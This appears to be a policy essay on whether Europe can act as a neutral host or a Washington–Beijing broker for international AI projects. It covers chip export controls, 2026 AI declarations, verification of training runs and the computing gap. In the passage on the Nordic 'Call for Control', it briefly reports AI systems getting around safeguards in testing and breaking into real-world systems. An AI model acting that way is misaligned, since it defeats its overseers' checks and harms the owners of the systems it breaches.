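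The EU describes China and the United States differently. In 2019 the Commission called China a partner in some fields, an economic competitor and "a systemic rival promoting alternative models of governance". It has never called the United States a systemic rival. The description of China affects research funding. Horizon Europe generally excludes organisations established in China from its innovation actions, which are grants for projects close to the market.

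Among European policies that bear on neutrality, Dutch export controls matter most for AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Since September 2023 ASML has also needed a Dutch licence to export the more advanced versions of an older type of machine, and a year later the government extended the requirement to two more models. The rules do not name China, but the Netherlands introduced them after reaching an understanding with the United States and Japan in January 2023. It accepted a real cost in doing so, since China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

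In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order allowing it to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, citing bad management and the risk that technology would leave Europe. It suspended the order that November. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch months earlier that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would have to be removed for the company to escape American restrictions. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure. Even if that is true, a Chinese institution with a stake in a European laboratory would find the episode worrying.

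The EU made a broader commitment in August 2025. It planned to buy $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025). Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) reports that the EU also agreed to match American security requirements so that it could get sensitive technology. The South China Morning Post noted that the text refers to preventing leaks to "destinations of concern", a phrase that usually means China, and that Washington evidently still expected to control where the chips went.

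The chip purchases are weak evidence of alignment. Libertatea reports that 96% of the AI chips used in the EU already come from the United States, so European companies would have bought more of them anyway. The promise on security requirements matters more, because it concerns who may use the chips afterwards. A host that had adopted American rules on access could not credibly promise impartiality between American and Chinese users.

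It is less clear how firmly the promise binds Europe. The German Marshall Fund (2025) points out that the joint statement is not legally binding. The European Parliament approved the trade deal by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*), but the legislation covers tariffs, not chip security. It also lets the Commission suspend the EU's concessions if the United States breaks its side of the deal. Both sides have neglected some of their other promises. At its early 2026 rate, for example, the EU would take about 16 years to buy the American energy it promised to buy in three.

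Europe also rents much of its computing from American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had roughly 70% of the European cloud market in 2025, and European providers had about 15%. A 2018 American law lets U.S. courts order those companies to hand over data they control, even when the servers are in Europe. In Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026), an executive of the French consultancy Capgemini says European alternatives cost up to 40% more.

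A European host can't fully protect an international body from American sanctions. In February 2025, the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The Netherlands hosts the court under a treaty and wanted it to work normally, but that treaty can't compel an American software company to disobey American sanctions. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft software with a German open-source package. An AI project could change its email provider just as easily, but it has no comparable substitute for American chips.

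### Chinese scientists on American chips

If a European laboratory bought several thousand Nvidia chips for a data centre in the Netherlands and invited Chinese researchers to help study how large models fail, American export rules would still apply to the chips.

The sale itself should cause little trouble, because the Netherlands is an ally and the strictest rules apply to buyers whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. If a Chinese university became a part owner of the laboratory, American officials might question whether to keep treating the buyer as purely Dutch.

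A Chinese researcher on the laboratory's payroll could probably use the machines without an American licence. The United States treats giving controlled technical information to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, but running a program on a chip reveals very little about how to make one. The rules are less clear for a researcher employed by a university in Beijing who logs in from there. American rules have mostly treated renting out computing power as a service, which needs no export licence. In May 2025, however, the US Commerce Department warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows that a model trained for a Chinese customer will serve military or intelligence purposes. It is hard to prove what a general-purpose model will be used for, so a cautious laboratory would refuse such access.

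The answer would almost certainly be no if the researcher's employer was on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Several leading Chinese AI institutes are on it. Installing Chinese chips for the laboratory's Chinese partners would not solve the problem either, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules.

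So the law leaves some room for Chinese participation, at least by individuals. The laboratory's directors would still hesitate to use it, because they would need new chips every few years and Washington could delay the next order without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. European authorities might object first, since France already requires government clearance for foreigners who work in its sensitive laboratories, and the EU has promised to keep its security requirements in line with American ones. If the Dutch host admitted American researchers after a week and kept Chinese ones waiting for a year, it would fail the test of impartial conduct even if it never formally excluded anyone.

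An Indonesian or Brazilian researcher would face few of these obstacles under current rules, but the rules change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an order that gave 18 allies almost free access to advanced chips and set limits for most other countries. Ten EU members were among the 18. Poland and Luxembourg, now founders of EFAI, were not, and neither were Austria and Switzerland, despite their neutrality. The Trump administration withdrew the order in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Had it stayed in force, a multinational project in Warsaw would have needed US approval for the number of chips it could install.

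The founders could make a host's promises easier to believe by publishing the grounds on which the project refuses researchers, requiring a member vote before the project applies any foreign government's export rules more strictly than it legally must, and stocking chips well ahead of need. These steps would not remove American control over the chip supply, but members could at least see when the host was acting under pressure.

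### The quarrel over AI controls in 2026

Europe's relations with Washington worsened in June 2026, when President Trump, citing national security, ordered the American company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models. On 12 June Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order treated German banks the same as Chinese ones. The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026) reports that 70–80% of Europeans use American AI models, and that France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned in August of a "kill switch" that foreign suppliers could use to coerce or punish Europe.

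Ursula von der Leyen has also changed her tone. She told French employers that the world had lost its certainties and that American strategic protection could no longer be assumed (von der Leyen, 2026, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference*). At a technology summit in Paris on 2 December, she said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, according to the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro. It was notable for a Commission president to group the United States, an ally, with China, a "systemic rival".

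At that summit, the leaders of six EU countries and eight companies issued a joint declaration, the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (Élysée, 2026). They promised to keep control over regulating companies in their own jurisdictions and to coordinate export controls when dealing with major partners. The Dutch prime minister and the head of ASML signed. If European governments kept these promises, Washington would have less influence over which machines China may buy, but nothing in them suggests that China would get more machines.

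European governments also reacted to the June order by asking Washington for better treatment. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) describes how European leaders lobbied for "trusted partner" status at that month's G7 summit. Trusted partners would get the best American models and could use them to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. Diplomats argued that sharing among allies would help keep China from catching up. Similarly, von der Leyen announced in September that she would bring AI laboratories together to discuss the risks, and *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she had American laboratories in mind.

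The quarrel is therefore good evidence that Europe's interests differ from Washington's, but it does little to show that Europe is neutral. Europeans objected to American controls that restricted them, and few objected to the controls on China. Even if Europe became fully independent in technology, it could still treat China as a rival, and it might treat its own partners as customers for European products.

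Growing distance from the United States makes European governments more likely to refuse an American demand. The European Council on Foreign Relations found that only 16% of people in ten EU countries still saw the United States as an ally, while 20% saw it as a rival or an enemy. A leader who defied Washington over a shared laboratory might gain votes. But the same think tank notes that European leaders spent most of 2025 flattering Trump to limit the damage. The laboratory would also still run on American chips.

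### Can a regulator be neutral?

Some critics think Europe can't be an impartial host because it regulates technology more actively than anyone else. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and governments elsewhere had no vote on it. A project in Europe would be subject to rules that most of its members hadn't written. Companies might also suspect that anything they showed to a European testing laboratory would reach the officials who could fine them.

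The strongest objections to Europe's neutrality come from American politicians. In December 2025 the European Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It found that X had misled users with its paid blue check marks, made its advertising records hard to examine and obstructed researchers. According to the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Vice President J.D. Vance denounced the decision as an attack on American technology companies.

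Europe can regulate companies and still be impartial if it applies the same rules to everyone. European authorities have acted against Chinese companies too. Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mainly for sending Europeans' data to China, and Italy blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. The cases fall under different laws, so comparing the sizes of the fines proves little, but the actions against Chinese companies are evidence against the claim that Brussels simply targets Americans.

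Trade pressure is a more serious threat to Europe's impartiality. Under the 2025 deal, the EU agreed to address American concerns about its environmental rules. The Commission revised its deforestation law in May 2026, though American timber companies complained that the changes were too small. Stan considers it an open question whether the EU's rules for online platforms will survive American demands. If the Commission relaxed them for American companies alone, outsiders would conclude that a powerful enough government can get an exception. Refusing would preserve the EU's reputation for impartiality but make Washington less willing to let American companies work with a European project.

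Regulation also gives Europe interests of its own. The Commission wants European companies to compete with American ones, and it would help to fund the project while also enforcing the AI Act. To keep the project separate from enforcement, a treaty of its own could forbid staff to pass confidential results to regulators, except in an emergency defined beforehand. Auditors and doctors work under comparable rules. The Commission may not agree to this, because it might learn of a dangerous model later than it would like.

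The objection has less force for countries that sell little AI. The Kenyan or Vietnamese government may be glad that the EU, with its large market, has forced American and Chinese companies to document their models. Among respondents to the Southeast Asian survey who trusted the EU, the most common reasons were its support for international law (34.8%) and its stance on the environment, human rights and climate (33.7%). By a rough count, respondents cited that stance as a reason for trust more than four times as often as a reason for distrust.

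### Trusted more than the alternatives

Advocates of a European host can concede most of this and reply that no possible host is neutral in every sense, so a host only needs to be trusted more than the alternatives. That argument holds for a state that has decided to join some project and is choosing where. But a state that could also stay out needs more than that. It must trust Europe enough to make joining worthwhile, and how much trust that takes depends on the project. Partners in a frontier project would leave weights and expensive chips in the host's hands, while partners in a safety project would mostly risk their researchers' time.

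The reply is strongest for American allies outside the EU, such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They want a host that won't cut them off, and after June 2026 a European host looks safer to them than an American one. They don't need it to be neutral between Washington and Beijing, because they aren't neutral themselves. They also have reason to act together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can preserve real choices.

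Evidence from Southeast Asia also supports the reply, though Japan is a serious competitor. Respondents there trusted the EU more than either superpower, but Japan scored higher than the EU on general trust and almost as high as a partner for hedging. Preferences also differed by country. In Vietnam, 52.7% preferred the EU for hedging and 30.4% preferred Japan, while in the Philippines, an American ally, Japan led the EU by 44.1% to 29.9%. The region would have more reason to trust a project that Europe and Japan founded together than one that either founded alone.

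African survey respondents welcomed China's influence most and the EU's slightly less than that of the United States, which doesn't support the claim that Europe is more trusted than the alternatives. Europe may still be trusted enough, since half of the respondents welcomed its influence. Most also want partnerships with several powers at once, so their governments could join both a European project and a Chinese one. They would have more reason to join if they got a vote, because 71% of Africans want their countries to have a greater say in international bodies.

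The evidence from India and Brazil is weaker. Brazilians see the EU as distinct from the United States, which supports Europe's claim to neutrality. More than half of the Indians polled call the United States an ally, so Europe's ties to Washington may trouble them less than its trade rules or its habit of offering them terms that the founders have already agreed on.

For China, the case for Europe as a neutral host holds only in comparison with the United States. Chinese citizens fear the United States far more than they fear Europe, and Beijing would surely prefer a laboratory in Geneva or Vienna to one in California. But it could also build its own or ask for a site in Singapore. Europe's conduct on ASML, Nexperia and research grants gives China good reason to keep its money and models out of a European frontier project. Sending a few scientists to a safety project that publishes its results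 would risk much less, and China could withdraw them at any time.

The reply fails most clearly for Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations found that Russians now see Europe as more of an enemy than they do the United States. Russia is unlikely to join a project hosted in Europe under any arrangement while the war in Ukraine continues, and few of the founders would want it to.

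## Europe as a go-between for Washington and Beijing

A go-between needs less trust than a host does. The American and Chinese governments could let a European government arrange their meetings or draft a text for them without giving it any chips or models. How neutral it would have to be depends on the job.

### What a broker does

A broker may convene the parties, draft the text they negotiate, carry messages between them, verify that they keep their promises, or offer a place or organization that both can use.

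A European country needs little neutrality to host a few days of talks between Washington and Beijing, since Beijing evidently accepts US allies as hosts. American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm and Madrid during 2025, although Britain, Sweden and Spain belong to NATO. The two governments had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

A drafter mainly has to be useful. At Camp David in 1978, American officials repeatedly revised a single text for Egypt and Israel, although the United States was Israel's main arms supplier. Both countries accepted this partly because Washington could reward them for making peace. Europe can't reward the United States and China enough to secure their agreement, but its officials have experience drafting AI rules. For the AI Act, they had to define a "serious incident" and decide which general-purpose models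 pose a systemic risk.

Carrying messages between governments takes discretion and is most useful when they don't talk to each other. Switzerland, for example, has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. The United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, so they would need a messenger only when one of them refused to answer. This happened in February 2023, when the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

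Verification needs the most neutrality, or a substitute for it. The 1953 Korean armistice created a commission of neutral nations to check that neither side brought in more weapons. The two sides couldn't agree on a neutral team, so they settled for a balanced one. The American-led command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the Chinese and North Korean side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The arrangement didn't work for long. Each side accused the other of cheating, and in 1956 the American-led command stopped the inspections in the South.

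Europe could provide a meeting hall for a week or host a permanent laboratory. A laboratory would handle secrets, so its host would have to give most of the guarantees that ITER's members wanted from France. Sharing out the senior posts would help, as it did at IIASA.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Europe's best result as a convener came from Britain, which is outside the EU. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a general declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group that Britain had convened without China agreed to work with companies on testing new models.

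Fifteen months later, on 10–11 February 2025, France chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris together with India. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also lists the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* puts the number of signatory countries at 61, while The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* puts it at 58.

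Vice President Vance told the summit that regulation could strangle the industry and objected to what he saw as ideological interference in AI. He offered partnership to everyone present but warned that the United States would act against authoritarian states that used AI against its interests. The British government cited the "national interest".

Neither government was avoiding a heavy obligation, since either could have signed and changed nothing at home. The signatories recognise a need for dialogue and call for "a global reflection" on safety, development and human rights in the passage on governance, which Cepaz (2025) reproduces. They also welcome an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency.

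The Trump administration had taken office three weeks before the summit, which probably explains the American refusal better than any failure of French diplomacy. But a broker has to work with whoever governs in Washington. Britain's refusal also showed that European governments don't necessarily act together, even on a text that requires little of them.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

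By 2026 European leaders were working more to bring together other middle powers than to court Washington and Beijing. At the G7 summit in Évian that June, leaders discussed AI access and safeguards but didn't agree on a joint declaration. According to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*, President Macron said several democratic powers would start building a platform for common AI standards. Von der Leyen asked for closer cooperation between Europe and the United States, and Beijing was unlikely to see either proposal as an invitation to take part.

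The widest of these efforts began on 21 September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal at the UN General Assembly. President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eight of the countries are EU members. The others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders refer to AI systems that had recently got around safeguards during testing and broken into real-world systems, and they make three requests:

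- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

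Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the same day, Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports. The proposal comes closest in these texts to describing a role for a broker, since an institution that verifies and convenes would be of little use without the United States and China.

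Neither country signed at the launch, nor did Britain or France. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls it "just a call to action" but says it may be a sign that middle powers are building the networks they need.

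The list of signatories is still the best argument for Nordic leadership. Finland and Norway, both NATO members, attracted signatures from Gulf monarchies, a Central Asian neighbour of China and two large African countries. The democratic entry criteria that the Centre for Future Generations suggests would have excluded some of them.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Macron brought about 50 people together, many of them by video, on 9 November 2026. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, with ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published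 a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one of the ten companies, Sakana AI of Japan.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word. The difference is substantive because verification is the most sensitive job a broker can take on.

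American companies make up a large part of the list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while their own government took part without signing. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that Google, Meta and China did not sign either. The companies promised to:

- disclose what their models can do, where they fail and which risks they know of;
- support independent evaluation, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements";
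- build mechanisms to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use.

These promises could matter for a safety project, which would depend on such access. But the phrase "as appropriate" lets each company decide how much access to give. The signatories also plan to rely on an existing network of government testing institutes, which includes an American institute but no Chinese one. France may therefore have found a way to work with American laboratories when Washington holds back. To act as a broker, it would also need a way to work with Chinese laboratories, which it has not found.

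| Text | Governments that signed | United States | China | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Agreement to cooperate on identifying risks |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 or 61 countries and the EU | Refused | Signed | General aims, no duties |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the Commission's president | Did not sign | Did not sign | Requests to companies, governments and the UN |
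| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, later nine | Took part, did not sign | Did not sign | Voluntary promises by companies and governments |

The texts became more specific as the United States and China dropped out. Four cases are too few to show that the added detail caused them to leave, and the change of administration in Washington probably mattered more. But the pattern should worry anyone who expects Europe to broker an agreement with real obligations, because no European government has yet got both countries to sign one.

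It is also unclear who would speak for Europe. France did not join the September appeal at its launch, and Germany signed it but isn't on the lists for the Paris Call. Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, noted that no official EU representative took part in Macron's meeting, although the EU writes the rules its members share.

Four days after the Paris meeting, the 27 EU leaders met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that they wanted to speed up the use of AI while containing its risks. The head of Mistral told them that Europe had the technology and talent to lead the race. A broker can have its own interests, but Washington and Beijing would have reason to ask whether Europe wanted to slow the race or catch up in it.

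### Carney's coalitions and the technology stability board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave a different answer to the same rivalry in a speech at Davos in January 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) calls it his middle-power doctrine. Under it, countries should strengthen themselves at home and work abroad through "variable geometry", meaning a different coalition for each issue. In AI, the aim is to avoid having to choose between the two great powers and the giant American cloud companies.

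Solomon, Canada's AI minister, convened like-minded ministers on 18 September, three days before the Nordic appeal. Canada then renewed a partnership with Britain on AI security (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026). The two countries will develop compatible security standards, compare how they test models and may exchange staff. They will pass sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

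A coalition like this gives its members bargaining power, but it doesn't make them go-betweens. Its members choose each other for what they have in common, while a broker has to deal with a party that is not like-minded. The link to Five Eyes makes the partnership especially unsuitable for handling Chinese secrets. But a bloc of rich customers could press both rivals to accept a common safety standard, even if it weren't neutral.

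Canada has also proposed a technology stability board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 countries created that board after the financial crisis, with a small secretariat in Basel, Switzerland. The United States and China are both members. The board can't compel anyone. Its members agree on standards, write them into their own law and review each other's progress. In 2015, it set a minimum for the funds that the world's largest banks must hold to absorb losses. Most of those banks had until 2019 to comply, but China's had until 2025.

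If the new board worked the same way, it would suit Washington and Beijing better than an inspectorate. Each would keep its own regulator, and a common rule could be easier to accept if each had its own deadline. Europe could host the board and supply several of its members without having to act as the broker. But the comparison is imperfect, because regulators already had legal access to banks' books in 2009, and a failing bank could hurt every other country's banks within days. Few governments have comparable access to AI companies, and not all see a dangerous model abroad as their own problem.

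### The summit in Geneva

The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park moves to Geneva in 2027. Switzerland is in neither the EU nor NATO, so a Swiss chair could invite both the United States and China without representing an ally of either. Geneva also has the diplomatic missions and UN offices that such talks need, and countries too poor to send delegations around the world are already represented there.

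Switzerland's neutrality has lost some of its value since the country adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia, but China has continued to hold talks with the United States there. The harder problem is that a summit lasts only a few days, and its chair can convene governments and draft a text but can't check afterwards what they do. The Swiss could achieve more by using the preparations to negotiate one narrow text that both governments would sign, such as a common form for reporting serious incidents. Another broad statement would realistically, at best, repeat the Bletchley Declaration.

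Britain will chair the G20 in the same year, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to put AI at the centre. The United States and China are both full members, so neither would have to join somebody else's process. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Burnham also offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute.

### When the rivals talk directly

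On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a US-China channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios and Reuters reported. The next exchange was due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. The announcement came four days after the Nordic appeal, and the two governments had reached their agreement without a European intermediary.

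One view is that Washington and Beijing no longer need a broker. They can offer each other things they want, such as access to chips and minerals, and Europe controls few of these. They have also reached a sensitive agreement on their own: in November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. During an incident, a go-between would do harm by slowing communication. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other, officials would want to know within minutes whether their counterparts had ordered it, and relaying the question through Geneva would delay the answer.

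The Cold War offers some support for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their main arms treaties directly, using Helsinki, Vienna, Geneva and Reykjavik as meeting places. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, each sent its own inspectors to the other's bases, and for 13 years each kept a team outside one of the other's missile factories. Each side trusted its own inspectors more than it would have trusted neutral ones. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, but the countries along the route had no say in the messages it carried.

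The opposite answer is that direct talks create work for others, because agreements need checking. Suppose both governments agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size without testing it first. Checking this would be harder than counting missiles, because a training run consists of calculations done inside a building full of trade secrets. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method. Chips would occasionally save traces of the model they were training, the developer would hand over a record of the training, and an inspector would rerun parts of it to check that the record matched the traces.

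Neither government would want the other's inspectors to do this, because they would see pieces of its companies' best models. A third party could do the rerunning on machines both sides had examined and report only whether the developer had kept to the limit. A shared laboratory could also run the same dangerous-capability tests on American and Chinese models and give each government only the scores it was entitled to see. Whoever ran the laboratory would hold both countries' secrets, and so would raise all the same questions as a host.

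A neutral European country has started such work before, when the great powers weren't yet ready for it. In 1976 Sweden proposed a group of scientific experts in Geneva to work out how countries could detect underground nuclear tests by sharing earthquake records. The group ran worldwide trials over the next two decades, and its work shaped the monitoring system of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it. The treaty isn't in force, but its monitoring system is working and is run from Vienna.

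Direct talks between Washington and Beijing can also break down. China suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, a dispute unrelated to nuclear policy. Talks on AI could stop over a similar dispute. A technical body with other members could then keep working, and scientists from both countries would still have somewhere to meet.

Which answer is right depends on whether the two governments move from exchanging warnings to agreeing on limits. In September they mostly announced an exchange of warnings, which needs no European broker. Limits might need one, but the two governments could still choose their own inspectors, a UN agency or a country such as Singapore. Europeans can improve their chances by developing inspection methods now, much as the Swedes did. That work takes expertise and patience more than neutrality, but anyone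 who later used the methods in American and Chinese data centres would need both governments' trust.

American officials have so far attended European events without asking for European mediation. Vance offered partnership with the United States in 2025, and Bessent's attendance in November 2026 did not lead to a signature. China's signature on the 2025 statement shows that it is willing to join a text with a European sponsor, but signing did not require Beijing to accept a European go-between.

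### What the signatories have promised

All these texts are voluntary. The Nordic appeal mostly asks others to act, although its signatories include governments that could begin the coordination themselves. The Paris Call contains firmer promises. Governments will provide confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories will publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. But they recognise only the value of "exploring" whether an international cooperation mechanism would help.

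The companies also promised strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so each country decides what those standards require. OpenAI's main regulators are American, and Washington hasn't signed, so the promise adds little to what the company must already do at home. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks teeth, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he had nothing against the Call's contents but it would never work without regulators to follow up.

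None of the texts sets up a joint project. They provide no budget, staff, site or membership, and nobody has committed to training or testing a model jointly. The closest thing to one is the public repository of testing methods and results that the Paris signatories want to create, but their declaration doesn't specify who would run it. The international institution in the Nordic appeal would go further, but the leaders only asked UN members to explore it, and a body like the IAEA would set standards and verify compliance rather than build models. Europe might still host the institution, as Austria hosts the IAEA.

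## Europe's lag in computing power and models

Unlike signing a declaration on AI, joining a joint project commits a government to annual payments, so it will ask what it gets that it couldn't buy elsewhere. Europe can offer good research computers and strong scientists, but it has neither the best models nor enough compute to train them. A project to build frontier models would start well behind American companies whose products its members already use. A safety project would be in a better position, because EU law now lets the European Commission examine those companies' models.

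### The size of the gap

The EU has about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2026 and the United States about 78%, according to an estimate by the think tank Bruegel, cited in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tomorrow's market today* (2026). Abecassis and colleagues gave nearly the same shares for 2025. The world total grew a great deal in between, so Europe must have added chips quickly to keep its share.

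European governments can't count on all of that compute. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, says that most of the data centres now under construction in Europe serve American technology companies, as 冯 (2026) reports in *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*. Draghi adds that a data centre takes about 42 months to build in Germany and 24 in the United States, mainly because German permits and grid connections take longer.

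The gap in spending is even larger. Forecasts cited by the European Council on Foreign Relations suggest that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta will spend more than $700 billion in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. The Commission's InvestAI plan, at €200 billion, comes to about a third of that and covers several years. Most of it isn't public money. Warso and Keseru (2026) point out in *From Frameworks to Factories* that companies and investors pledged €150 billion of the total, and that the EU has no consistent way of labelling AI spending, which makes such figures hard to verify. The public money on offer for the gigafactories is at most €10 billion, which the four American companies would spend in about six days at the forecast rate.

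The comparison makes the problem look somewhat larger than it is, because the four companies are building for cloud customers around the world, while a joint project would only have to pay for its own research and training. But the companies can train a frontier model on a small part of what they build anyway, and a joint project would have to raise money specifically to train one.

The columnist Soumaya Keynes, in *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, counts one European model among the top 64 language models. Mistral is the best-known European developer. The Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, the best-known German developer, in April 2026, according to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*. Keynes's count shows how much choice a government already has without Europe, but not how far behind the European model is.

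### What EFAI's computing time could train

EFAI's seven founders are studying whether to give the laboratory 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, according to Libnanews. They have not yet committed themselves. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours, so the yearly allowance equals

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

running without pause. The table compares this with other European sites and with one American site. Chips differ in speed, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

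| Site or allowance | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Domyn, the Italian company that leads the EUROPA consortium | 5,760 | Company's own cluster, 2026 |
| EFAI's public allowance | About 11,400 | Under study; operations due to start in 2027 |
| Mistral's data centre near Paris | 13,800 | New in 2026 |
| Europe's most powerful AI factory | 25,000 | In place by July 2026 |
| One of the smaller gigafactories | 25,000, later 75,000 | Bidding open |
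| One of the larger gigafactories | 40,000, later 100,000 | Bidding open |
| xAI's complex in Memphis, Tennessee | About 200,000 | Early 2025; American companies have built larger sites since |

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Meta reported that training it took about 31 million GPU-hours, so EFAI's yearly allowance would cover about three such runs.

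Counting arithmetic operations makes it possible to compare EFAI with developers that used other chips. Meta's run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴ per chip per second. At that rate, EFAI could perform

10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

in a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about four times as many to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The newest chips are two or three times faster than the ones Meta used, so EFAI's position depends a lot on which machines the founders provide.

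This calculation assumes that the laboratory would spend its whole allowance on one model, which no developer does. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments, not for the final training runs of the models it released. If EFAI reserved a third of its hours for a main model, it could train one a year on the scale of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained in 2024.

More efficient methods would let EFAI do more with its allowance. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took only 2.8 million GPU-hours in 2024, so the allowance would cover about 35 runs of that size. But DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments, and larger companies can use the same methods on many more chips.

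The computing hours also have to come from chips in the same place, since a large model needs thousands of them working together. The founders haven't named the sites. If each of the seven governments offered part of a national machine, EFAI might have 11,400 chips in total but no site that could run a job on more than 2,000.

The allowance is generous for research. Divided among 100 teams, it would give each about 114 chips year-round, and few university groups have that many. EFAI could test new ideas and train medium-sized models, but it could not train a frontier model of 2027 or 2028. Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading training run to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, whereas EFAI's entire first phase is worth a little over €1 billion.

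### Delays to the gigafactories

The gigafactories are supposed to provide the scale that EFAI lacks. Their first deadline has now slipped several times:

- **30 July 2026:** EuroHPC opened the call for bids, more than half a year later than planned, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*. Bids were due on 12 November.
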